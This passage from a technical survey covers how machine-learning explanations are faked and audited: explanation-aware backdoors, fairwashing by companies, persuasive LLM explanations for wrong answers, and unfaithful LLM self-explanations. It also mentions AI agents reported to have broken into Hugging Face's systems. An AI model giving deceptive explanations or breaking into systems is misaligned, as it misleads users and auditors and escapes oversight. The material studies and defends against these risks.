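If the organisation has a clean copy of the model, it can compare the two files directly and find any replacement without running an explainer. The comparison is harder if the only clean model was trained by somebody else, because two untampered networks can also differ in their explanations. Comparing maps for ordinary images would probably still be enough to detect Heo and colleagues' attack, as the manipulation is visible there. A backdoor is visible mainly on images with the trigger, which the defender does not have. On ordinary images, the GradCAM maps of the backdoored ResNet20 differed from the originals by only about 0.1. The gradient maps differed by 0.6, but Noppel and colleagues do not report how much they would differ after harmless fine-tuning.

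Without a clean copy, a defender can try to remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning alternates between retraining the network on clean data and deleting neurons that seem unnecessary for processing that data. It assumes that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and Noppel doubts whether this holds when the backdoor changes only the explanation. He calls the question open, but he also cites Fang and Choromanska, who tested fine-pruning and three other defences on such backdoors in 2022, and he reports that not all of them worked. One of these defences, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that the network can be made to predict suspiciously easily, and an attack that leaves every prediction unchanged creates no such class.

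*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) presents a defence designed specifically against explanation-aware backdoors. After receiving a model, the user replaces its batch normalisation layers with another type of normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using averages and variances stored during training, so an attacker who trains the network also supplies those stored numbers. Noppel points out that the replacement changes the model's architecture, and that nobody knows whether the defence works against an attacker who expects it.

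Random noise is a poor substitute for these repairs. Heo and colleagues added noise to the parameters of a manipulated ResNet50, and the misleading maps survived about as well as the accuracy did. Noppel and colleagues added noise to the images instead, and the network's accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a tenth of the noise level needed to disturb the backdoor.

A defender may not find a backdoor until somebody uses it, so Noppel recommends monitoring the model in operation. The defender can collect suspicious inputs over time and retest the model on them.

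### Using explainers of different types

A network trained to fool one explanation method does not necessarily fool others. After Noppel and colleagues trained a network against GradCAM, its GradCAM maps were 0.04 away from the attacker's target, its Relevance-CAM maps 0.35 and its gradient maps 2.3. An analyst who compared GradCAM with gradient saliency would have seen them clearly disagree. Heo and colleagues found that an attack can transfer from one method to another much more often than in reverse. In ResNet50, an attack on LRP that moved the map to the picture's frame also fooled GradCAM for 42% of the images, while the same attack on GradCAM fooled LRP for less than 1%.

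This protection disappears if the attacker includes all the explainers in the training objective. Noppel and colleagues did this with three explainers, and the maps from each came close to the target, but accuracy on triggered images fell to about 80% when the attacker wanted to keep the predictions unchanged. Smoothing failed for a similar reason. SmoothGrad slightly weakened a backdoor trained against plain gradients, but a network trained against SmoothGrad itself reached the target again, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two points. In Heo and colleagues' test, where the maps had to mislead on ordinary images too, VGG19 lost about ten points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes) before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

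Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can never know which explainer an analyst will use, and that training against all of them would probably take too much computing power. But an operator who publishes the name of its explainer, so that others can check its explanations, also tells the attacker what to train against. The operator can keep the attacker partly uncertain by choosing a second explainer at random for spot checks. The second should work differently from the first, for example LIME alongside GradCAM. The joint attack covered only explainers that use the network's internal values, so it is unclear whether one network could fool both those and explainers like LIME, which use only its inputs and outputs.

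Analysts can also test a map against the network's behaviour, much as Heo and colleagues did with their pixel test. If GradCAM highlights the dog's head in an image that the network classifies as an automobile, the analyst can cover the head. If the classification stays the same, something else in the image is responsible, and covering other areas in turn may reveal the trigger. Noppel and colleagues did not try this on their backdoors. The test would also produce false alarms, because a network can recognise a real automobile from its wheels when the highlighted windscreen is covered.

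## Explanations from a company whose model cannot be inspected

A refused loan applicant normally has no access to the bank's model, so she cannot run LIME on it, compare it with a clean copy or choose the reference data. The bank gives her both the decision and a reason. An auditor is in much the same position when a company treats its model as a trade secret and answers questions with an explanation it has prepared itself. A company that wants to hide discrimination then does not need a biased classifier that switches rules when LIME or SHAP queries it, because the company can choose which explanation to hand over.

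### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. In their main scenario, a group of people who suspect discrimination demand to know how the company decided their cases. The company used a complex, unfair model, but it gives the group a much simpler one and presents it as a description of how the complex model works. The group can read the simple model and confirm that it matches the company's decisions in most of their cases.

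The simple model in their experiments is a rule list, a series of if-then rules that apply in order until one fits, with a default answer for everyone else. An example would be "if debts exceed 10,000 euros, refuse; otherwise, if income exceeds 40,000, approve; otherwise refuse". Their search program, LaundryML, looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the company's model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' shares of positive answers, and K is the number of rules. The company sets β according to how fair the list must look and λ according to how short it must be. For each setting, the program returned 50 lists, and the company could pick the most convenient one.

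An explanation can hide much of a model's unfairness while disagreeing with the model in only a few cases. Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A rule list offered as an explanation makes the same decisions, except that it refuses five of the men the model approved and approves five of the women it refused. The list approves 45 men and 35 women, so its gap is only 10 points, although it agrees with the model in 95% of cases.

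Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on random forests trained on two public data sets. Among the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the real model, they chose the one that agreed with the model most often. For the Adult Income census data, this list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. Its unfairness between men and women was 0.058, against 0.13 for the real model. A tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the real model and last for the rule list.

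For COMPAS, unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the explanation matched only 74.8% of the decisions it was supposed to explain. Anyone who received one of the other decisions can discover the mismatch by applying the explanation's rules to their own case.

The company can also answer each complaint with a different rule list. The researchers simulated complaints from women in the census test who had received negative predictions. With the strongest emphasis on fairness, LaundryML found a list with no unfairness for every one of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because each list had to agree with the real model only about the person who complained. A list that gives everyone a negative prediction would meet that condition while treating both groups equally.

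*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, covered four data sets and several types of model. Its most detailed results are for explanations in the form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Explanations with less than half the unfairness of the real model still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in the Adult Income data, 96% in the Marketing data, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in a set of Taiwanese credit card records. The credit card result is weak evidence about hiding discrimination, because the real models' unfairness on that data was already at most 0.04.

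The follow-up also tested two ways an auditor might expose the deception. One is to test the explanation on new people. The 2019 experiments had suggested that a fairwashed explanation fits the complaining group slightly better than other groups, which an auditor might detect. But in the larger follow-up, most of the explanations agreed with the real model about as often, and looked about as fair, for people the company had not seen when it prepared them, and only a minority fitted noticeably worse.

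The other check is to wait until the company updates its model and see whether the old explanation still fits. In one example, an explanation prepared for a neural network matched its predictions for 95% of people, and those of three other types of model for 93% to 95%. All four models had learned from the same data and were about equally accurate, so they probably made the same predictions for most people anyway. If a company changed its lending policy substantially, its old explanation might be harder to defend.

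### Many explanations fit, and the company chooses

Fairwashing works because a simple model can rarely copy a complex one exactly, and many simple models may come almost equally close. Statisticians call these similarly good models a Rashomon set. Models in the set can match the real model's decisions equally often and still differ greatly in how they treat two groups.

Aïvodji and colleagues therefore propose measuring the range of unfairness among all simple models that agree with the company's model to a given degree. If all of them are about as unfair as the company's model, the company cannot fairwash without losing agreement. If some are much fairer, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the company's decisions are fair. The range was wider for the Adult Income census data than for COMPAS, which is consistent with fairwashing working better on Adult Income. An auditor can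 calculate this range without seeing inside the model, but needs its decisions for a sizeable group of people.

The company may not have to say anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan if she had belonged to that group, or that she would have received it with twice her income. Both statements can be true of the same model, and the bank will prefer the second.

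In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out that regulations did not specify what counts as a valid explanation, which they saw as a loophole for dishonest companies. Popoola and Sheppard go further and call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations rather than an unusual attack. They are right that an honest company is as free to choose its explanation as a dishonest one. But a company that uses this freedom to hide a large fairness gap may leave a pattern in the explanation's errors.

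### Comparing the errors for each group

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look for this pattern. They start from the fact that an honest simplification can also make an unfair model look fairer, which makes auditing harder. The bank approves 50% of men and 30% of women. Suppose an honest simple model approves 90% of the people the bank approved and 10% of those it refused, in both groups. It then approves 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50% of men and 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34% of women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Whenever both groups have the same two rates, the simple model's gap is the bank's gap multiplied by the difference between those rates, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 here.

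A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove deception. But in this honest case, the simple model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, whereas fairwashing produces mistakes that go against one group and favor the other. The rule list with ten changed decisions refuses 10% of the men the bank approved but none of the women it approved. It also approves 7% of the women the bank refused but none of the men it refused.

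The FRAUD-Detect method calculates these rates for each group and measures how much they differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the result exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the explanation as fairwashed. The auditor needs the complainants' records, the decisions they received and the ability to query the simple model, but does not need access to the company's real model.

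In tests on COMPAS with decision trees as explanations for a random forest, halving the apparent gap between racial groups quadrupled the divergence. A company that knows about the method can keep the divergence below the threshold while it searches for a fair-looking explanation. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this for a model with a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present an explanation with no gap and escape detection, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107.

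Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their detector withstands an informed opponent, because even at the stricter threshold the company could hide half of the gap. An even lower threshold would let the company hide less, but it would also flag more honest explanations whose mistakes happen to differ between groups. Auditors would have to choose the threshold without an honest explanation of the same model for comparison.

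An auditor who has the decisions can find the gap by counting them, as with the biased COMPAS classifier. Fairwashing of this kind therefore mainly threatens people who see the explanation but not the other decisions. FRAUD-Detect instead tests whether the company tailored its explanation.

### The bouncer problem

A single applicant has much less information to work with than a group. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer may have refused her because of her skin colour, but he will give her a reason she is likely to accept and cannot check.

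Suppose a bank refuses everyone over 60 who owes more than 10,000 euros, and nobody else. Anna is 62 and owes 12,000. The bank sends her a letter refusing her application and saying that it does not lend to people with debts above 10,000. Anna can confirm that her debts are above 10,000 and that the stated rule would lead to a refusal. But a bank that ignored age and applied the debt rule to everyone would have sent her the same letter.

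Le Merrer and Trédan prove that, for any single decision, a company can find a rule that ignores the protected features and still gives the same result. When there are only two possible decisions, exactly half of all rules that ignore those features give that result, because each rule has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two matches the decision the applicant received. The company can choose a plausible rule from this half and explain that rule instead of its real model. If the real model is a decision tree, the company can produce such a rule automatically by removing the questions about protected features and keeping the branches that this applicant follows.

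Suppose Anna meets Ben, who is 35. He also earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000, but the bank approved his loan. Under the rule in Anna's letter, the bank would have refused him too. If their files differ only in age, age must have influenced the decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair of possible applicants exists if and only if the model uses a protected feature. Two applicants who form such a pair can therefore expose a lie that neither could detect alone.

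Exact matches are rare. If Ben has also worked for his employer longer than Anna, the bank can attribute the different decisions to that, and the pair no longer proves discrimination. It still proves that Anna's letter was wrong, because the letter presented debts above 10,000 euros as enough for a refusal. Any approved applicant with debts above that amount proves the same, whatever their other circumstances.

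Le Merrer and Trédan assume that each explanation states a sufficient reason for the decision, and they acknowledge that users cannot catch a company by comparing explanations that don't. If Anna's letter had said only that her debts lowered her score, as a SHAP report would, Ben's approval would not contradict it. Applicants who want to compare their letters are therefore better off with definite rules than with lists of contributing factors, even though a list may describe a complex model more accurately.

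### How many comparisons it takes

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard it is to find a contradictory pair by searching at random. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four features as discriminatory: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. For each of 50 people, they replaced these features with those of the other 49 and checked whether the network's decision changed. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases on average when they swapped all four features together, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status.

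If each comparison has a chance p of revealing a contradiction, the chance that n independent comparisons all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce this chance to 1%, a user needs about 107 comparisons when p is 4.25% and about 1,700 when p is 0.27%. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 for this level of confidence, but those numbers correspond to a 0.1% chance of missing the contradiction.)

These numbers would discourage an individual, but they come from networks that were not built to discriminate, and the protected features may have had little influence on most of their decisions. If a protected feature decided half of the cases, seven comparisons would be enough. The method finds frequent discrimination easily, but even a long search can miss a model that uses a protected feature only in borderline cases. A search that finds nothing makes widespread discrimination unlikely but cannot rule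 it out.

A company can also obstruct the search by limiting how many queries each user can make. Le Merrer and Trédan found contradictions in about 8% of cases when they filled in the protected features with random values instead of values from real people, but they warn that the company might recognise such profiles as artificial.

Applicants can avoid both obstacles by pooling the decisions and reasons they have already received. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest shared systems for this, and cryptographic protocols that would make explanations provable. To pool their files, applicants must share details of their income and debts with someone they trust, and pooling helps only if enough of them have similar files.

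A second source of information can also expose a company that gives an auditor false answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) simulates a platform that falsifies some of its answers so that it appears to meet a fairness requirement of 80%. In the example, an auditor who relied on these answers alone wrongly concluded that the platform complied once it had falsified more than 32% of them. An auditor with a second source counted how often the two disagreed. This count rose as the platform falsified more answers, so the changes that made it look fairer also made it easier to catch. The method works only if the platform does not also control the second source.

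### How much access an auditor needs to detect false answers

Some auditors can demand more than the model's answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much this helps. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers on artificial data and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query about one case with the model's response to another. The developer picks the most similar case that has the opposite prediction and roughly the same confidence, so the false response looks plausible.

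Goyal and colleagues then trained neural-network detectors to tell honest responses from swapped ones. They varied how much of the classifier the detector could access, the number of queries to each classifier and the detector's size. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a swapped response more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

When the detectors received only the predicted class, their results stayed at about 0.50, regardless of detector size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average result by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with all of this information, the average was only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger detectors rarely did better than smaller ones, except for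 the very smallest.

An "approved" on its own looks the same whichever application produced it, but the values inside the classifier depend on the application's details. They can therefore reveal that the classifier processed a different application from the one the auditor asked about.

Access mattered much less when the auditor only wanted to measure the gap between two groups in the model's predictions. With the larger networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. A company could therefore reasonably argue that an auditor measuring outcomes does not need to see inside the model, as long as the answers are honest. But the auditor may need the internal values to check whether they are.

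Audits without internal access may still work despite the result for the predicted class. An auditor can compare many answers from the same model, as Carmichael and Scheirer's CAD-Detect does for similar cases, or compare the answers with decisions that real people received. Each detector judged one response at a time and had neither kind of evidence.

The experiment may also make detection with internal access look easier than it is. The simulated developer passed on the genuine internal values for the other case rather than inventing them. Goyal and colleagues expect faking several layers consistently to be harder than changing a single output, but they did not test a developer who tried. Their detectors also learned from labelled examples of the same manipulation they later had to find. In a separate test on lies told by large language models, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on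 the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. Finally, the developer falsified predictions, not explanations, so the figures may not apply to a false reason for a correctly reported decision.

Outside investigators often get less access than these experiments assume. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation that followed a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The case illustrates how much control a company can keep over an inquiry into its own systems, although it did not involve loan explanations.

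### What the evidence from Facebook shows

Facebook has explained advertisements to its users through a button labelled "Why I am seeing this". Le Merrer and Trédan report that Andreou and colleagues studied these explanations in 2018 and found that they are "incomplete and can be misleading". Some incompleteness is unavoidable, because Andreou and colleagues counted up to 893 features that could play a part in placing an advertisement, too many for a short message to list. But omitting a feature can still mislead the user. For example, if an advertiser selects parents who have recently moved house and the explanation mentions only that the user is a parent, the explanation is true but gives the user no reason to suspect that the move mattered.

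This finding concerns a system with real users, but it does not show that Facebook deliberately falsified anything. Andreou and colleagues conjectured only that a malicious provider could use incomplete explanations to hide its true reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan go too far when they present their theorem as formal proof that Facebook's explanations cannot be trusted. The theorem proves that a user with one explanation cannot rule out a lie, which is true even if the company is honest, so it is not evidence of what Facebook did.

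Proving that a company deliberately falsified an explanation would require evidence of what the company knew. For example, logs might show that the software had identified one reason and that somebody had instructed it to display another. Contradictory explanations given to two users are not enough, because a software error, outdated data or careless wording could also produce them.

The evidence for fairwashing comes from researchers who simulated a dishonest company using public records or artificial data. They showed that the deception is feasible and that some obvious checks miss it. None of their studies documents a real company deliberately falsifying its explanations or provides a basis for estimating how often this happens. The lack of a documented case in this research is only slightly reassuring, because a false explanation can be consistent with everything its recipient can check,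 and the logs that would expose it belong to the company.

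## Persuasive written explanations for wrong answers

A reader who cannot check a language model's answer may judge it by how competent the written explanation sounds. An attacker can exploit this by making the explanation for a wrong answer more convincing without changing the answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan studied this effect in *When AI Persuades* by asking 205 people to rate their trust in right and wrong answers to exam questions.

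The attacker in the study can change only the explanation, not the question, the model's answer or the options on the screen. Fan and colleagues assume three ways of doing this. The first is to alter the instructions that the model receives with each question. In a hospital, one central template may set the style of all explanations, so a single change would affect every doctor who uses the tool. The second is to retrain the model on examples that teach it to argue misleadingly. The third is to interfere with software between the model and the screen, such as a component of a financial assistant's website that can rewrite text but has no access to the model.

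The researchers gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B a question and an answer they had already chosen, and told it to justify that answer. They did not carry out any of the attacks described above, so the experiment measures how readers react once an attacker controls the text, but not how hard it is to gain that control. It also does not show how an attacker would know which answers are wrong. An attacker who did not know this would have to make every explanation more persuasive, including those for correct answers.

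The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each participant received 40 tasks, and the AI's answer was wrong in 30 of them. Participants saw the question, the AI's answer and a short explanation, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and chose the main reason for their rating: the explanation, their own knowledge, their attitude to AI or something else.

### The trust miscalibration gap

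For a question q and a style of explanation s, the trust miscalibration gap is

ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the correct answer, with a benign explanation

Suppose readers rate the correct answer to a question about drug doses at 5.0 on average and a wrong answer at 4.5, so the gap is −0.5. A gap near zero is good for the attacker because readers trust both answers about equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more. The trust-retention ratio expresses the same comparison as a percentage, here 4.5 / 5.0 = 90%. The ratio makes attacks look somewhat stronger than they are because the rating scale starts at 1. Even if every reader gave the wrong answer the lowest rating, the ratio would be 20%.

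Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for correct ones (4.59). However, these averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings for which participants named the explanation as their reason. Over all ratings, the averages were about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for correct ones, which widens the gap from 0.06 to roughly 0.37.

The selection matters because participants who recognised a wrong answer probably gave their own knowledge as the reason, which removed them from the main comparison. Among ratings based on participants' own knowledge, trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. The 99% therefore applies mainly to people who could not check the answer. Still, 92% is high, and even participants who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale.

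### Which explanations kept trust highest

The researchers varied the explanations along four dimensions, which gives 126 possible combinations.

| Dimension | Plain version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Bare statement of the answer | What-if scenario, decisive features, analogy, step-by-step argument, stated confidence, reframing |
| Evidence | Patterns the model has learned | Citations and statistics, equations or proofs |
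| Tone | Neutral | Flattering, empathetic |
| Presentation | Plain text | Visual emphasis, such as bold type or bullet points |

Step-by-step arguments with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis had the largest gap (+0.91). Explanations that reframed the question, also with citations and a neutral tone but in plain text, came second (+0.86). Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every field. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous explanations imitate how experts communicate.

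The evidence for citations is stronger than the evidence for a neutral tone. People trusted neutral explanations more than flattering or empathetic ones in most fields, but six of the ten highest-ranked combinations had a neutral tone, and so did six of the ten lowest-ranked. The exact ranking is also unreliable, particularly for combinations with equations or proofs, which appeared only in mathematics and logic questions and averaged at most about 20 ratings each. An analogy with a proof and a neutral tone had a gap of −3.51 with visual emphasis and −1.51 without it, and much of that difference is probably due to chance.

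Trust depended more clearly on the question. GPT-4o, another language model, had graded each question's difficulty beforehand.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
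| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On hard questions, and in business and medicine, participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the differences between fields to whether a subject is driven by facts or requires logic or interpretation. This explanation fits politics and history poorly, since history exam questions depend heavily on facts. The participants may simply have known more about history than about medicine.

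Trust fell by about 0.2 points for wrong answers among participants with a high-school diploma or some college education, and by 0.5 to 0.6 among those with a degree. It fell by only 0.14 among 18- to 24-year-olds, but by about 0.5 or more in every older group. The age and education differences may partly reflect the same pattern, because the researchers recruited some participants at a university, and many of the youngest were probably students who had not yet finished their degrees.

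Fan and colleagues' data hardly support their claim that people with strong initial trust in AI are also among the most vulnerable. Trust fell furthest in this group, from 5.78 to 4.61, and people who only somewhat trusted AI rated wrong answers higher, at 4.80. Judging by its number of ratings, the group also had only about five people.

Trust declined slightly over the survey, by about 0.2 points in 40 tasks. After ten "detected" attacks in a row, participants rated the next answer at only about 2. But every rating from 1 to 3 counted as a detection, so the longest streaks probably came from people who gave low ratings to almost everything, and the result does not show that people learn to recognise the attack.

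### What the ratings can show

The comparison between right and wrong answers does not isolate the effect of persuasive wording. *When AI Persuades* defines a benign explanation as one without a framing strategy, but describes the experiment as using the same template for right and wrong answers. If the benign explanations were plainer, correctness and wording changed together, and persuasive wording may have made up for the error. If both used the same template, the comparison measures how well readers spot wrong answers, but not what the attacker's wording adds. Measuring that would require comparing persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer.

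The participants also never chose an answer themselves, so the study cannot show how often a rating of 4.5 would lead somebody to act on a wrong answer. In the sample task, participants rate how much they trust the explanation, although Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as willingness to rely on the answer. The crowd workers in Schneider and colleagues' study of film reviews came closer to making a real decision, because they had to judge whether the classifier was right.

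Fan and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound for real systems, where time pressure and richer interfaces may increase misplaced trust. This is doubtful, because the survey discouraged participants from checking anything. It warned them whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. The participants were university recruits and online workers, and their ratings had no consequences. A doctor who can look up a source and is responsible for the patient may be harder to mislead, though perhaps not when in a hurry.

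### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran a smaller experiment in *How do I fool you?* that better isolates the effect of the explanation, because all participants judged the same model. It effectively tested on people the kind of fairwashing that Aïvodji and colleagues simulated.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail decision should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and considered prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court the most relevant. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students considered most relevant. The classifier consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show the real model to some participants and only an explanation to others.

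The explanations were also sets of rules, and each matched the classifier's decisions in more than 97% of test cases. A misleading explanation can be this accurate because features that correlate with race and gender can replace them in the rules. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the classifier or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Would deploy the model |
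|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | shown | absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | absent | absent | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | shown | shown | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | absent | shown | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little (9.1% is one student out of eleven). But a difference as large as one in eleven versus seven in ten would rarely arise by chance alone. The students' written comments also show that they looked mainly for race and gender.

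All of the students had at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge. This did not protect them from being misled, because the explanations left out exactly what they would have objected to. The participants in *When AI Persuades* could compare a wrong answer with what they knew, but the law students saw only a description of the model, with no individual decision that they could recognise as wrong. Asking whether they would deploy the model is closer to a real decision than asking for a trust rating, but the students had no model to deploy and were not yet judges or lawyers.

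### Why a paragraph is harder to check than a score

An auditor who doubts a SHAP report can run SHAP again with the same model, reference data and settings, and the numbers should match apart from small sampling differences. A written explanation has no such fixed algorithm behind it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input each time it runs, so a different explanation on a second run is not evidence of tampering. An operator can record the instructions, settings and random seed to make the text easier to reproduce, but this only helps to show that nobody altered it. The model may still have stated a reason that did not influence its answer.

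*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have no correct explanations to compare with, so they can only check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does this by changing one detail in a question and asking it again. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model justifies its answer by describing this as generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes, and should not give it as a reason if the answer stays the same.

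This test covers only the details that somebody thinks to insert, and random variation can also change an answer. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. The model may therefore give a different answer when asked to explain than it would have given otherwise.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting another model's behaviour when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. At that rate, a predictor that gets 70 out of 100 cases right without explanations would get about 80 right with them. The explanations clearly contain information about how the model decides, but about 20 of the 30 errors would remain.

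*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit the input so that their own answer would change, then tested whether the edit worked. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no steady improvement above a modest level of capability. The two tests measure different things, since a model may find an edit that changes its answer and still explain the original answer badly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem because the conclusions vary with the task and the model.

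Models that nobody has tampered with also give reasons that had no influence on their answers, so an auditor who finds such a reason cannot conclude that somebody tampered with the text. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not protect the reader from a wrong answer, since a model that confuses two drugs could describe its reasoning accurately and still recommend the wrong one.

### Checking sources and fixing the format

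Fan and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none of them. In one, software would look up every citation and figure in an explanation, mark each as verified or unverifiable, and block or downgrade explanations with unverifiable claims. This addresses the kind of evidence that most consistently raised trust.

In the survey's sample task, the explanation cites a physiology textbook, with authors and ISBN, for a claim about swallowing. To verify the explanation, software would have to confirm that the book exists, find the relevant passage, check that it supports the claim, and check that the claim supports the answer. The last check is the hardest, because an attacker can select true statements that favour a wrong answer. If the software then marks each statement as verified, the explanation may become even more convincing.

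That last check would be easier for a reader if the evidence were separated from the wording. The system could list each source, the relevant passage and its connection to the answer in a fixed format, with no other prose. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest step-by-step explanations that state uncertainty explicitly and leave little room for free phrasing. A fixed format would remove flattery and empathy, but in most fields these earned less trust than a neutral tone anyway. An attacker could still use citations and step-by-step reasoning, both part of the highest-ranked combination.

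Stating the model's uncertainty may not help much either. Explanations that stated the model's confidence and added a proof in a neutral tone had the third-highest gap, +0.79. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changes in wording can change a model's reports about itself, such as "I'm uncertain", while its functional state stays the same. It would be safer for the operator to measure how often the model is right on similar questions and display that figure instead of the model's own report.

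### Signing the text between model and screen

Pachl and colleagues recommend digital signatures for explanations in general. For written explanations, a signature would help against software that rewrites the text on its way to the screen. The server that runs the model would sign the text, and the reader's device would check the signature before displaying the text. The signature should cover the question, the answer and the explanation together, because otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine explanation from another case.

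Signing explanations does not protect against altered instructions or a retrained model, because the server would sign the misleading text too. The operator could also sign the approved instructions and record which version produced each explanation, so that investigators could later find an unauthorised change. Software that legitimately translates or shortens explanations would invalidate the original signature and would have to sign its own version. Neither *When AI Persuades* nor *How do I fool you?* tested signatures, so neither shows how users would react to a failed signature check.

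### Warnings and follow-up questions

A warning is useful if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in correct ones. If it lowers the average trust ratings from 4.4 and 4.8 to 3.4 and 3.8, the gap stays the same and users only trust the system less. Fan and colleagues suggest warnings for fields where errors are especially risky, but did not measure the effect.

Lakkaraju and Bastani warned all the students in their study beforehand that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, yet most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender still trusted the model. Because every group received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether trust would have been higher without it. The warning was also rather abstract. A student would have had to work out from the word "correlation" that the model might be using race even though the explanation did not mention it.

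Lakkaraju and Bastani had more success when they let people ask for other explanations. The six remaining law students used an interactive tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the rate among students who saw the classifier itself. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but this is the only defence that either study compared with having no defence.

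The tool helped because it answered questions about race correctly. If a language model has been manipulated, the altered instructions, retraining or rewriting software that shaped its first explanation may also shape its answers to follow-up questions. The user would need to ask a separate system or a person who knows the subject.

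## ExpProof: a cryptographic proof that an explanation was computed as promised

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a bank prove, without revealing its model, that it ran the explainer it named and that it explained the same model that made the loan decision. A digital signature on a loan refusal cannot show either of these things. The bank sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a small proof file, which the applicant's computer can check in a fraction of a second.

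ExpProof is meant for situations where a bank has a reason to cheat, because an applicant could use an honest explanation in court to prove discrimination. If the model is secret, the bank could decide with one model and explain another, use a different model for selected applicants, or replace the model after an audit. It could also run LIME with many settings and keep the result that looks most harmless. Yadav and colleagues consider it infeasible for an individual applicant to check explanations for contradictions, because the applicant would have to collect many decisions.

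### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

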